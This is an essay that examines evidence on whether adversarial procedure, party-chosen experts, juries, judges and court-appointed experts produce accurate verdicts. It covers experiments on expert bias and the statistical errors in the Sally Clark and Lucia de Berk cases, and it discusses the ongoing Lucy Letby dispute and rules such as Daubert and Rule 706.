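Some defence lawyers never look at the evidence prosecutors disclose to them, so the disclosure does not help their clients. National Affairs summarises a study of felony cases in four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020, where prosecutors shared evidence on digital platforms that logged who opened it. A substantial number of defence lawyers never did. The rate varied with the seriousness of the charge, the lawyer's experience and whether the lawyer was court-appointed or privately hired, among other factors.

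Exoneration registries probably understate how common poor defence work is, because it consists mostly of things the lawyer did not do, and these leave little trace unless a later court looks for them. The European registry does not try to record it. Studies of defence funding offer more direct evidence than exonerations of how much of the problem comes from lack of money.

Most American defendants never get to cross-examine a witness. Suppose an innocent person faces ten years in prison and sees a one-in-five chance of conviction at trial. The expected sentence from going to trial is two years, so pleading guilty in exchange for six months can look like the better choice. In Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested what they were carrying, and the tests came back negative. Their lawyers could have prevented these convictions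 by waiting for the results. In the four years to 2016, courts there cleared nearly 140 people of drug possession.

Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada in 2019, after the authorities accused her of causing the death of a foetus by taking drugs. The prosecution had promised to seek probation, but the judge sent her to prison. Two years later, at a hearing before a different judge, medical evidence indicated that nobody could say whether there had been signs of life after the birth. An addiction specialist said there was no evidence that anything she had done had caused a stillbirth. The second judge threw out the conviction. Because Frazier had pleaded guilty, the evidence against her was not tested in court until that hearing, where it failed.

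### The case for more adversarial testing

Defenders of adversarial procedure can fairly reply that many of these people never had a proper contest between two sides. The Harris County defendants had no trial, Dotson's jury never heard that his accuser was also type B, and Dennis's lawyer never saw the receipt. In the transcripts Garrett and Neufeld studied, defence experts appeared in 19 trials. They gave valid testimony in all of them and often pointed out flaws in the prosecution's science. More defence experts would surely have exposed more errors.

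A Dutch murder case that Toglia and colleagues describe lends this reply some support. The court convicted a man largely because material from under the victim's fingernail contained his DNA. He said that she had scratched him in an argument two weeks earlier and broken a gel nail, which she then repaired herself. Experts thought it unlikely that his DNA could have lasted so long and survived a fire. Researchers from a university project that investigates doubtful convictions wondered if the repair had sealed his DNA inside the gel. They put donor blood under four students' nails, covered it with gel, and recovered the donor's DNA from six of eight samples two weeks later. This makes his story far more plausible, though it does not prove him innocent. The experiment was simple, but apparently only people looking for an innocent explanation thought of it.

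The reply works less well for the other failures. Davis had an expert, and Whitley's lawyer objected immediately. An opponent also cannot use knowledge that nobody has yet. *Report finds bad forensic evidence leads more wrongful convictions*, in Criminal Legal News, describes a later study of forensic errors, which found that most errors in hair comparison came from work that met the accepted standards of the time. A defence expert trained to those standards might well have agreed with the prosecution's. Changing the procedure would not have been enough either. Toglia and colleagues cite a comparison of the United States, Australia and Switzerland, which concluded that all three systems, including the inquisitorial Swiss one, had failed to deal with deep-seated problems in forensic science.

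Making the two sides compete harder could worsen some of these failures. Paying for a defence expert gives the accused evidence to argue with, but making prosecutors keener to win gives them more reason to withhold a receipt and, on Simon's account, makes them less able to see that it matters. The proposals that would have helped Dennis, such as opening the whole police file to the defence, make the search for evidence less partisan and give the opponent more to work with, because they reduce each side's control over its own evidence.

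## Can lay factfinders choose correctly between opposing experts?

Paying for more defence experts helps innocent people only if the factfinder can tell which expert is right. In the bridge case, the parties choose which engineers the court hears, the engineers may come to favour the side that pays them, and the judge or jury cannot check the engineering. Fixing one of these three problems may not fix the others. An honest engineer can still hold an unusual opinion, and a court may be unable to understand even an honest engineer with ordinary opinions.

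### Shopping for an expert

The way each side chooses its expert can mislead a court even when every expert is sincere. Suppose engineers are asked how much of the hangers' weakness came from corrosion, and their answers follow a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The town wants a low figure and the firm a high one. If each consults ten engineers and calls the one whose answer helps it most, the court will on average hear about 35 per cent from the town's expert and 65 per cent from the firm's. Two engineers picked at random would typically differ by only 11 points, so the profession looks much more divided than it is.

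A court could take the midpoint between the opposing experts' positions, as in Kobayashi and Froeb's model of adversarial procedure, but that fails when expert opinion is lopsided. If 95 engineers in 100 think the design was sound and 5 think it was faulty, the court still hears one engineer from each group, and the trial format doesn't show which one holds the majority view.

Experts also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists about work on death penalty cases. Strong opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence than for the prosecution, and were more likely to refuse such cases altogether. Supporters were more willing to take them from either side. The survey measured what psychologists said they would do, not their testimony, but it suggests that the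 pool of available experts can favour one side before anyone hires them.

### Leaning towards the client

Studies of actual cases have found that experts' conclusions tend to favor the side that hired them. Such studies cannot show whether lawyers picked sympathetic experts or the experts became sympathetic once hired. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated these two explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by randomly assigning experts to sides.

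Researchers offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders if they agreed to do some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Of these experts, 108 scored offenders from the same four sets of real case records. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence.

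Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores in each group followed a bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the experts were impartial. The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring systems, in which experts judge traits such as lack of remorse, than on the other, which is based mostly on recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. In the bridge case, one would expect bias to have little effect on the measured thickness of a hanger and more on an estimate of how fast it had corroded.

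The experts were assigned to sides at random, so the lawyers' choice of experts cannot explain the result. The experts had only brief contact with their supposed clients, and months of working with a legal team might produce a stronger effect. On the other hand, they might have been more careful if they had expected an opponent to cross-examine them on each score.

The experts may have sincerely read the evidence in their side's favour, as Simon argues prosecutors do, and *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that feeling part of a team encourages this. Kötz noticed such a pull in himself in London, but he may be unusual in noticing it. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, and believe that willpower and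 introspection can correct it. Sincerely swearing to be impartial may therefore not make an expert any less biased.

Experts who work for the state instead of a litigant also face this pressure. In *Considering Forensic Science*, Scobie (2018) describes how police often tell forensic examiners whom they suspect and send them a single sample to compare. She cites a review of four American crime laboratories in which fewer than 10 per cent of reports dissociated the suspect from the victim or the crime scene. This may be partly because the police usually send samples from people who are guilty, so the figure is a poor measure of bias.

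### Two experts who know the answer

It is hard to tell how well a factfinder handles opposing experts when nobody knows the right verdict. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, instead of a legal case.

For each problem, the experimenters picked two participants at random to be the experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the other participants whether to choose "a" or "b", and was free to lie. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which expert was on their side. They had 60 seconds to answer. They gained 50 cents if they were right, lost 50 cents if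 wrong, and gained nothing if they left the problem blank.

In some versions, the experts also had to give reasons and could reply to each other, up to three times each, and the listeners read the transcript. In others, the experts paid a fine for lying. The table gives the listeners' estimated earnings per problem, in cents. (The estimates come from a statistical model, which is why one exceeds the maximum of 50.)

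| What the listeners received | Lower maths scores | Higher maths scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts, answers only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Two opposed experts, with reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Answers only, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Answers only, $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |

Bare assertions from two opposing experts did not help the listeners who were worse at mathematics. Reasons raised these listeners' earnings from 7 cents to 27, but the entire gain came on the easy problems. On the hard problems, which fewer than half of people could solve unaided, they earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 without. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most listeners could not follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying. This is discouraging for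 courts and for AI debate, since both need opposing arguments to help most when the question is too hard for the judge to answer alone.

A $1 fine for lying worked much better on hard problems, although an expert could gain up to $5.50 by fooling everyone. Courts can seldom copy this fine, because the experimenters could detect every lie by knowing the right answer.

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger listeners, but they have less evidence for this than for the claim that reasons help. When experts had to pay $1 for each reason they gave, the gap was not statistically significant, but at 11 cents it was almost as large as the 12-cent gap without reasons.

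Competition had some value even when the experts gave no reasons. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2008), an earlier analysis of these experiments, found that competition produced enough truth-telling to improve listeners' decisions overall. This fits the rise from 2 cents to 13 on hard problems. If the hostile expert sometimes tells the truth, the two experts will sometimes agree, and an answer that known opponents agree on is probably right.

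These experts were students who had their listeners' attention for about a minute, and many of them chose their reasons from a list. Professional experts with a week in court should be able to explain more, but they can also mislead more skilfully.

### Does a critic teach jurors or only make them doubt?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court treated cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional protection against shaky expert evidence. This protection works only if hearing a critic makes jurors better at telling sound research from flawed research, rather than just less trusting of research in general.

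Suppose that, without a critic, jurors rate both a sound study and a flawed one at 80 out of 100. If critics lower the ratings to 75 for the sound study and 30 for the flawed one, the criticism has helped jurors tell the two apart. If both ratings fall to 50, the jurors have only become more doubtful, and an opponent can discredit good science as easily as bad.

In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera describes a 2008 experiment she ran with Lora Levett. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented research, and the quality of the research methods varied between transcripts. Some jurors read no opposing expert testimony, some read ordinary opposing testimony, and some read testimony from an opposing expert who directly addressed the first expert's methods.

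The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no more sensitive to flaws in the defence expert's research. Jurors also voted guilty more often when the opposing expert testified, whether or not that research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. General doubt hurts whichever side depends more on its expert, which in this trial was the defence. Kovera also reports that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to such flaws.

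Another experiment, with 155 mock jurors in a sexual assault trial, gave a more hopeful result. The prosecution's hair comparison evidence was invalid, as in many of the trials that Garrett and Neufeld examined. Jurors acquitted more often when a defence expert explained the limits of the evidence, while instructions from the judge made no difference. But because the evidence was always invalid, the experiment could not show whether jurors understood the criticism or had simply stopped trusting experts. Testing that requires sound evidence for comparison, as in Levett and Kovera's design. Summarising the research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera says that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws.

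### Judging by credentials

Jurors who cannot follow an expert's argument may judge the expert instead. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), the psychologists Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a man's illness. The psychologists varied how technical one scientist's language was and how impressive his credentials were.

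When an expert witness spoke plainly, jurors relied mainly on what he said, and his credentials made little difference. When his testimony was highly complex, they found him more persuasive if he had better credentials. In later experiments, Cooper and Neuhaus found that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who earned high fees and testified often, but again only when the testimony was complex.

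Relying on credentials is sensible in daily life, where a professor of chemistry usually knows more about PCBs than a general practitioner does. It is less useful in court because both sides can look for an expert with a distinguished career. If factfinders rely on credentials when they can't follow the testimony, a party with impressive experts and a weak argument also has a reason to make the testimony harder to follow.

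### What real juries discuss

Most of these mock jurors saw a short trial and decided alone, so they had no chance to correct one another. Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and colleagues filmed the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona. About half the cases concerned traffic accidents, and many involved doctors testifying for opposite sides.

The jurors discussed what the experts had said, compared it with the other evidence, and were suspicious of fees and of witnesses who seemed to be advocates. They did not simply defer to the expert with the longest list of qualifications. Arizona lets jurors put written questions to witnesses through the judge. The 50 juries submitted 829 questions, many of them to get the kind of clarification that Damaska said jurors usually cannot get.

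This is good evidence that jurors try hard and use relevant considerations, but it can't show that they reached the right answer. A disputed neck injury is also much easier to discuss than a statistical model. According to the legal scholar Valerie Hans, research methods, statistics and estimates of probability are among the kinds of scientific evidence that jurors find hardest.

### Are judges any better?

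Most professional judges are lay factfinders too, although they are more used to evidence. In a survey published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues asked 400 American state trial judges about the criteria for sound science that the Supreme Court had listed in *Daubert*. These judges decide whether juries may hear a given expert. Most of them strongly supported their role in screening evidence, but only 4 per cent showed a clear understanding of error rates and only 5 per cent of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong.

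These figures may understate judges' ability to evaluate research, since someone who cannot define falsifiability to an interviewer might still notice that a study had no control group. Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested this more directly in 2000 by asking 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study, which was sound in some versions and had a serious flaw in others. The flaws made no significant difference to the judges' decisions.

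Judges also struggle with probability. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave American federal magistrate judges a problem about a barrel that rolls out of a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90 per cent of the time and a properly secured one 1 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 carelessly secured ones and 999 properly secured ones break loose, so the chance that this barrel was carelessly secured is only about 8 per cent. About two in five judges chose the right range, 0 to 25 per cent, and about as many chose 76 to 100 per cent.

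There is little reason to think that replacing a jury with a judge would solve the problem. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) treats it as one that both share. Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries disagreed no more often in difficult cases than in easy ones, though both could have misunderstood the same evidence. Judges do have practical advantages. They can ask an expert to explain a point again, they learn from one case to the next, and in many courts they must write down their reasons, which lets others find mistakes. Juries have the advantage of numbers, since one of twelve jurors may know some statistics. No study has established that either group is clearly better at choosing between experts.

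### Sally Clark and the one in 73 million

In November 1999, an English jury voted ten to two to convict Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. The boys had died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998, and experts for the two sides disagreed about what the physical signs meant. The prosecution's best-known expert, the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden natural deaths with no known cause) in a family like Clark's was 1 in 73 million.

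He had squared the estimated chance, 1 in 8,543, that a baby in such a family would die this way. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so one cot death may make another more likely. If the first death raised the second baby's risk tenfold, the chance of two deaths would be 1 in 7.3 million.

Even if the figure were exactly right, it would only be the probability that an innocent family would suffer two deaths, while the jury needed the probability that a family with two deaths was innocent. Confusing the two is a further error, called the prosecutor's fallacy, and many of the magistrate judges made the same kind of mistake about the barrel.

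Suppose that in a country with 20 million two-child families, 1 family in a million loses both children to natural cot deaths and 1 in 4 million loses both to murder. That makes 20 families with natural deaths and 5 with murders, so 80 per cent of the families that lost both children are innocent. A prosecutor could truthfully say that two natural deaths were a one-in-a-million event, but a juror who took this as the chance that the mother was innocent would understate that chance by a factor of 800,000. In 2004, the mathematician Ray Hill estimated from British data that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one. Other evidence, such as injuries, could still point strongly to murder in a particular family, but the rarity of cot deaths alone could not.

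Clark's trial included some of the safeguards of adversarial procedure. A defence pathologist objected that squaring the figure was an oversimplification, and the judge warned jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics. But the defence did not call a statistician, and nobody gave the jury a calculation like the one above. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, so nobody knows how much the squared figure influenced them.

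Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted criticisms of the figure but thought the other evidence overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society publicly protested about the calculation the following year, but her release resulted from hospital records that her husband obtained. They showed that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that the second boy had an infection. The Criminal Cases Review Commission sent the case back to the Court of Appeal, which quashed the convictions in January 2003, after Clark had spent more than three years in prison. The judges added that the misleading statistics alone would probably have been reason enough to quash them.

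### Lucia de Berk and the one in 342 million

Professional judges tried the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk without a jury. A court in The Hague sentenced her to life imprisonment in 2003 for murdering patients in her care, and an appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven in 2004. At the first trial, an expert calculated a 1 in 342 million chance that an innocent nurse would have been on duty at so many deaths and emergencies.

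In one children's ward, all eight suspicious incidents had happened in de Berk's 142 shifts, out of a total of 1,029. The expert calculated the probability of this happening by chance, did similar calculations for two other wards where she had worked, and multiplied the results. Multiplying them makes a nurse look more suspicious simply for having worked in several places. If a nurse had average luck on every ward, half of innocent nurses would have worse luck on each, yet multiplying the halves for twenty wards would give about one in a million.

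The list of incidents was also unreliable. Investigators compiled it when they already suspected her, and an ambiguous collapse was more likely to count as suspicious if she had been there. A list made this way will show a nurse at nearly every incident even if she has done nothing. The calculation also ignored ordinary differences in how often nurses witness emergencies. Richard Gill and two other statisticians later allowed for these differences and put the chance of an innocent nurse witnessing so many incidents at a few per cent. In a country with many thousands of nurses, such coincidences are common.

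On appeal, the defence called its own experts to attack the figure. The court then said that its verdict did not rest on a calculation of probability. It relied mainly on evidence that de Berk had poisoned a baby with digoxin, a heart drug, and treated that as support for finding murder in less clear cases. But doctors had reclassified several of the deaths as suspicious only after learning how many had occurred on her shifts, so the coincidence still influenced the medical evidence after the court had set the figure aside.

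Outsiders prompted the correction. The philosopher of science Ton Derksen and his sister, the doctor Metta de Noo, publicly criticized the judgment in detail, and statisticians petitioned for a new trial. A committee that the Dutch authorities had created after the Schiedam case reviewed the evidence, and the Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008. New medical assessments found that the baby had probably not been poisoned, and the prosecution itself asked for an acquittal, which the court granted in April 2010. De Berk had spent more than six years in prison.

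These cases show that both a jury hearing party experts and a panel of professional judges can make this mistake, but two notorious cases cannot show which system makes it more often. In both, the court heard the objection to the number well before the conviction was overturned, but the judges thought the verdict could stand without the number. Unlike the jury, the Dutch court gave written reasons, which was an advantage because critics could examine them step by step.

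### The dispute over Lucy Letby

A similar dispute is still running in England. Lucy Letby, a former nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Juries convicted her in 2023 and, on one further charge, in 2024. The prosecution's medical experts told the first jury that she had harmed babies in ways that included injecting air and giving them insulin. A chart showed that she had been on duty for all the suspicious incidents. Unlike in the Clark and de Berk cases, nobody gave the jury a figure for the odds of coincidence.

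Letby's defence cross-examined the prosecution's experts but called no medical expert of its own. Most of the disagreement between experts has therefore taken place since the verdicts, and no jury has heard it. In February 2025, a panel of 14 specialists led by the Canadian neonatologist Shoo Lee said it had found natural causes or poor care, and no medical evidence of deliberate harm. The prosecution had used a paper Lee co-wrote on air in the bloodstream. Private Eye, a magazine that has published much of the criticism, reported that by April 2025 Letby's barrister had submitted 23 reports from 24 experts to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC).

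The insulin evidence shows how technical the dispute is. The body releases C-peptide when it makes insulin, so a blood test with high insulin and low C-peptide suggests that the insulin came from outside the body. UnHerd (2025) reports that the prosecution expert Peter Hindmarsh drew this conclusion about Baby Y, and that other prosecution experts agreed. Critics answer that the type of test used can give misleading results and that the babies may never have received insulin. At the trial, Letby accepted that somebody had given two babies insulin but denied that it was her, so the jury had no reason to question a point that experts now dispute.

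Those who defend the convictions say the case never depended on one test or one chart. The jury heard months of evidence from doctors, nurses and several kinds of specialist, saw Letby's own notes, and heard her answers under cross-examination. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024, after considering evidence from Lee. The Independent reports that her lawyers later announced that the main prosecution expert, Dewi Evans, had changed his position on three of the babies, which Evans has denied. CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026) reports that a public inquiry into the hospital, which took the convictions as its starting point, concluded in September 2026 that the hospital could have prevented some of the killings.

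In January 2026, prosecutors decided against new charges against Letby concerning nine other children because they concluded that the evidence did not meet their test for bringing charges. The police said they were confident that it did, according to The Independent's *No further criminal charges to be brought against killer nurse Lucy Letby* (2026).

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) can refer a case to the appeal court if new evidence or argument creates a real possibility that the conviction will not stand, according to its *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026). It will not decide whether Letby is guilty. The CCRC asked for the defence's confidential files in February 2025 and received them in December. The files may show why the defence called no medical expert, which matters because an appeal court can be reluctant to hear evidence that a party could have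 used at trial.

IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked the CCRC for an urgent review in November 2026, citing reported clinical safety concerns involving Hindmarsh and alleging that these should have been disclosed. Separately, the Metropolitan Police have been making inquiries for the CCRC since the summer into one aspect of the original investigation. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. The police inquiry therefore concerns what a witness saw and did rather than a disagreement about science.

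Neither the 24 experts who criticise the convictions nor the prosecution's experts are a random sample of their professions, so the number of experts on each side is weak evidence of which side is right. As of early December 2026 the convictions stand, and the CCRC has not yet announced whether it will send them back to the Court of Appeal.

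## Do court rules for expert evidence improve decisions?

Courts try to limit misleading expert evidence with rules that let a judge exclude it and rules that change who chooses the experts or how they testify. Researchers have mostly measured how often judges use these rules and whether participants like them. They know much less about whether the rules make decisions more accurate.

### Keeping out unreliable experts

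For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted a scientific technique only if specialists in the field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced that test in the federal courts in 1993 with *Daubert*, a case in which two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The Court held that a trial judge must decide whether an expert's reasoning is reliable before a jury hears it. The judge can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains this requirement in general terms and covers engineers and accountants as well as scientists.

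Suppose the firm's engineer in the bridge case measured corrosion on one hanger and assumed that the other thirty-nine were just as bad. The town asks the judge to exclude his opinion. Until recently, many judges would have left the matter to the jury and said that the town's lawyer could raise it in cross-examination. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements of Rule 702 as questions about how much weight the evidence deserved. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule's text has stated that the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets each requirement, so the firm would have to show that one hanger was enough data.

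*Daubert* changed what judges excluded, at least for a while. RAND researchers Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill studied federal civil opinions from 1980 to 1999 and found that judges rejected a growing share of challenged expert evidence in the years just after the decision. The share later fell, perhaps because lawyers had stopped offering their weakest experts. But if *Daubert* were stricter than the old test, defendants sued in states that kept the old test should have moved their cases to federal court more often. In 2005, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon found no good evidence that they did.

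Neither study could show whether judges excluded the right experts. The Florida judges whom Kovera and McAuliff surveyed were no more likely to exclude a flawed study than a sound one, which suggests that judges may struggle to tell good research from bad. If so, stricter screening mainly hurts the side that needs an expert to prove its case. In a civil case that is usually the plaintiff, who may lose before trial if the judge excludes their only expert on causation.

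Prosecutors should face the same difficulty in criminal cases, but they seldom do. The legal scholar Michael Risinger reported in 2000 that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2009 that the rules on admitting evidence were not enough to fix the problems of forensic science. So judges appear to have used the rule least against the kind of testimony that helped convict Dotson and Davis.

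### Evidence that is relevant but misleading

Rule 403 lets an American judge exclude even accurate and relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time. Because the danger must substantially outweigh that value, the evidence is admitted in doubtful cases.

Withholding evidence can improve a decision if factfinders would overreact to it. Suppose the other evidence leaves a jury thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the accused is guilty, and learning of an earlier conviction for a similar crime should double the odds. The correct probability is then 67 per cent. Jurors who multiply the odds by ten will reach 91 per cent, which is further from the correct figure than the 50 per cent they would have stayed at without hearing about the conviction. If they only tripled the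 odds, they would reach 75 per cent and do better by hearing about it. A judge applying Rule 403 therefore has to estimate both how much the evidence proves and how much the jury will think it proves, and usually has no data on either.

Experience with a related rule suggests that judges often get this wrong. Rule 609 governs when prosecutors may use a defendant's earlier convictions to attack the defendant's honesty as a witness. For crimes that didn't involve dishonesty, the conviction's value as evidence has to outweigh its prejudicial effect. Furman reports that the committee reviewed the case law and found many courts misapplying this test by admitting convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime charged. Appeals seldom correct these mistakes, because a defendant who stays silent to keep the conviction out cannot appeal the ruling. In May 2026, the committee voted 7 to 2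 to recommend a stricter test.

Exclusion also works best when one person rules on the evidence and another decides the case. A judge can keep a jury from hearing about an earlier conviction, but a judge sitting alone has to hear about it to exclude it. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who gave magistrate judges the barrel problem, published further experiments in 2005 in which judges often failed to disregard information they knew was inadmissible.

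### The case for the German expert

In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), Langbein argued that American courts should let judges rather than lawyers take the lead in gathering facts. He put particular emphasis on expert witnesses, whom he said American trial lawyers call "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune. In *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, Bryant quotes him dismissing Wigmore's praise of cross-examination, the usual remedy for this problem, as "nothing more than an article of faith".

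German judges often choose experts from lists of specialists certified by professional bodies, and tell them what to find out. The expert writes a report, the parties comment on it, and the court can call the expert to a hearing or order a new report if the first is unsatisfactory. Because the court chooses the expert, neither side can select one who favours its case. An American referral service, by contrast, advertised that it would supply the name of a second doctor if the first did not agree with a lawyer's legal theory.

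The usual objection to court-appointed experts is that they can also be wrong, and nobody in the courtroom may be able to tell. A judge appoints an expert to supply knowledge the judge lacks, and the parties' lawyers usually lack it too. This was the difficulty in Timmerbeil's example of majority and minority methods.

German law has some protections against this. A party can file a report from its own expert, but to prove what the report claims, it has to ask the court to appoint someone to confirm it, according to Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025). A guide from the International Association of Defense Counsel says that the court's expert must consider the party's report, and that the parties may bring their own experts to the trial to help question the court's. *Civil Liability of Court-Appointed Experts in German Law* says that a court-appointed expert whose report is wrong through gross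 negligence or intent can also be liable for the resulting losses. That should deter carelessness, but it offers little protection against a careful expert who shares a mistaken view with most of the profession.

So the German system permits an informed challenge, if a party can pay for one. Whether the challenge improves decisions depends on how well the judge handles it. Suppose the court's expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and the judge follows the expert unless an objection sounds convincing. Without objections, the judge is wrong in 10 cases in 100. Suppose also that the losing side always objects, and that its adviser exposes half of the expert's real mistakes. This corrects 5 of the 10 errors. But if the judge also accepts 1 in 10 of the objections to correct opinions, that adds 9 errors, and the error rate rises to 14 per cent. On these figures, objections reduce errors only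 if the judge rejects more than about 94 per cent of the unfounded ones, and a more accurate expert would raise that threshold.

This strengthens Langbein's case, at least where a profession mostly agrees. It doesn't show that German courts are more accurate, and no study has yet compared German and American judgments with an independent record of the truth. Ronald Allen and three colleagues replied to Langbein in 1988, calling for more details and fewer generalities. Samuel Gross had defended American procedure on another ground in 1987, arguing that inefficient litigation has value.

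### Why American judges seldom appoint experts

American federal judges already have the power that Langbein wanted them to use. Rule 706 lets them appoint their own experts, whom both sides can cross-examine. The drafters' note to *Rule 706* cites several earlier American schemes, including one for impartial medical experts, so the idea was not new when the rule took effect in 1975.

In *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging asked why judges so rarely appoint their own experts. They sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges on behalf of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20 per cent) had appointed an expert under the rule at least once. Those 86 judges had made about 225 appointments over their whole time on the bench, though just over half had made only one.

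Judges had opportunities to appoint experts. Of 38 judges who had appointed a single expert, 29 told Cecil and Willging that their most recent trial had involved scientific or technical evidence. Judges were also open to the idea, since 87 per cent of those who answered the question thought appointed experts would help in at least some kinds of case.

The 68 judges interviewed by telephone, all of whom had appointed experts, gave better explanations. Most saw an appointment as an extraordinary step for the rare case in which the parties' evidence had left them unable to assess the facts. They were not disenchanted with adversarial procedure in general. The parties hardly ever suggested an appointment, and judges often recognised the need only just before trial, when it was too late to find someone. Paying the expert was a problem when one side had no money. Judges found suitable people more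 easily than one might expect, mostly because they used their personal and professional contacts, but an expert chosen this way may reflect the judge's social circle more than the profession.

In malpractice cases, court-appointed experts typically broke a deadlock between the parties' doctors. In patent cases, they more often explained the technology to a judge sitting without a jury, with both sides' agreement. Judge Carl Rubin routinely appointed doctors when the parties' experts flatly disagreed about whether someone had an asbestos-related injury. He and a co-author reported in 1991 that these doctors found no asbestos-related condition in about two thirds of the people they examined. If those doctors were right, many of the parties' experts had been finding injuries that were not there.

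Cecil and Willging found that an appointed expert's testimony or report strongly influenced the outcome. Such influence is desirable if the expert is right, but it is also what critics of the single expert fear. The study could not show whether the experts' influence improved decisions, because nobody knew the correct outcomes. Twenty years later, Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, still described the practice of appointing experts as rare. He had served as a neutral economist for Judge Richard Posner in patent litigation.

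### Four scientists and the breast implants

The best-known American use of neutral experts followed thousands of claims that silicone breast implants had caused diseases of the immune system. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had to decide under *Daubert* whether juries could hear the plaintiffs' experts. He asked four independent experts for advice. The court's opinion, *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 1996), described this process as apparently unique in federal practice. *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants* (Sanders and Kaye, 1997) recounts that he then excluded all testimony that the implants cause autoimmune disorders.

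Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal claims from across the country, appointed a separate national panel. According to Business Insurance's *Judge convenes medical panel to assess breast implant claims* (1997), it consisted of an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. They spent three days in July 1997 hearing experts from both sides. This combined the two procedures, because each side's experts still presented the science, but to people who could follow it. In late 1998 the panel reported that the evidence did not show that silicone implants caused the systemic diseases at issue.

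We have unusually good reason to think the panel was right, because a committee of the US Institute of Medicine examined the question separately and reached much the same conclusion in 1999. But the two groups relied largely on the same published studies, so a flaw in those studies would have misled both. Jasanoff observes in *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* that litigants commission much of the scientific evidence that reaches American courts. Although a neutral panel can weigh such research more skilfully than a jury, it can't easily make up for studies that were never done because nobody funded them.

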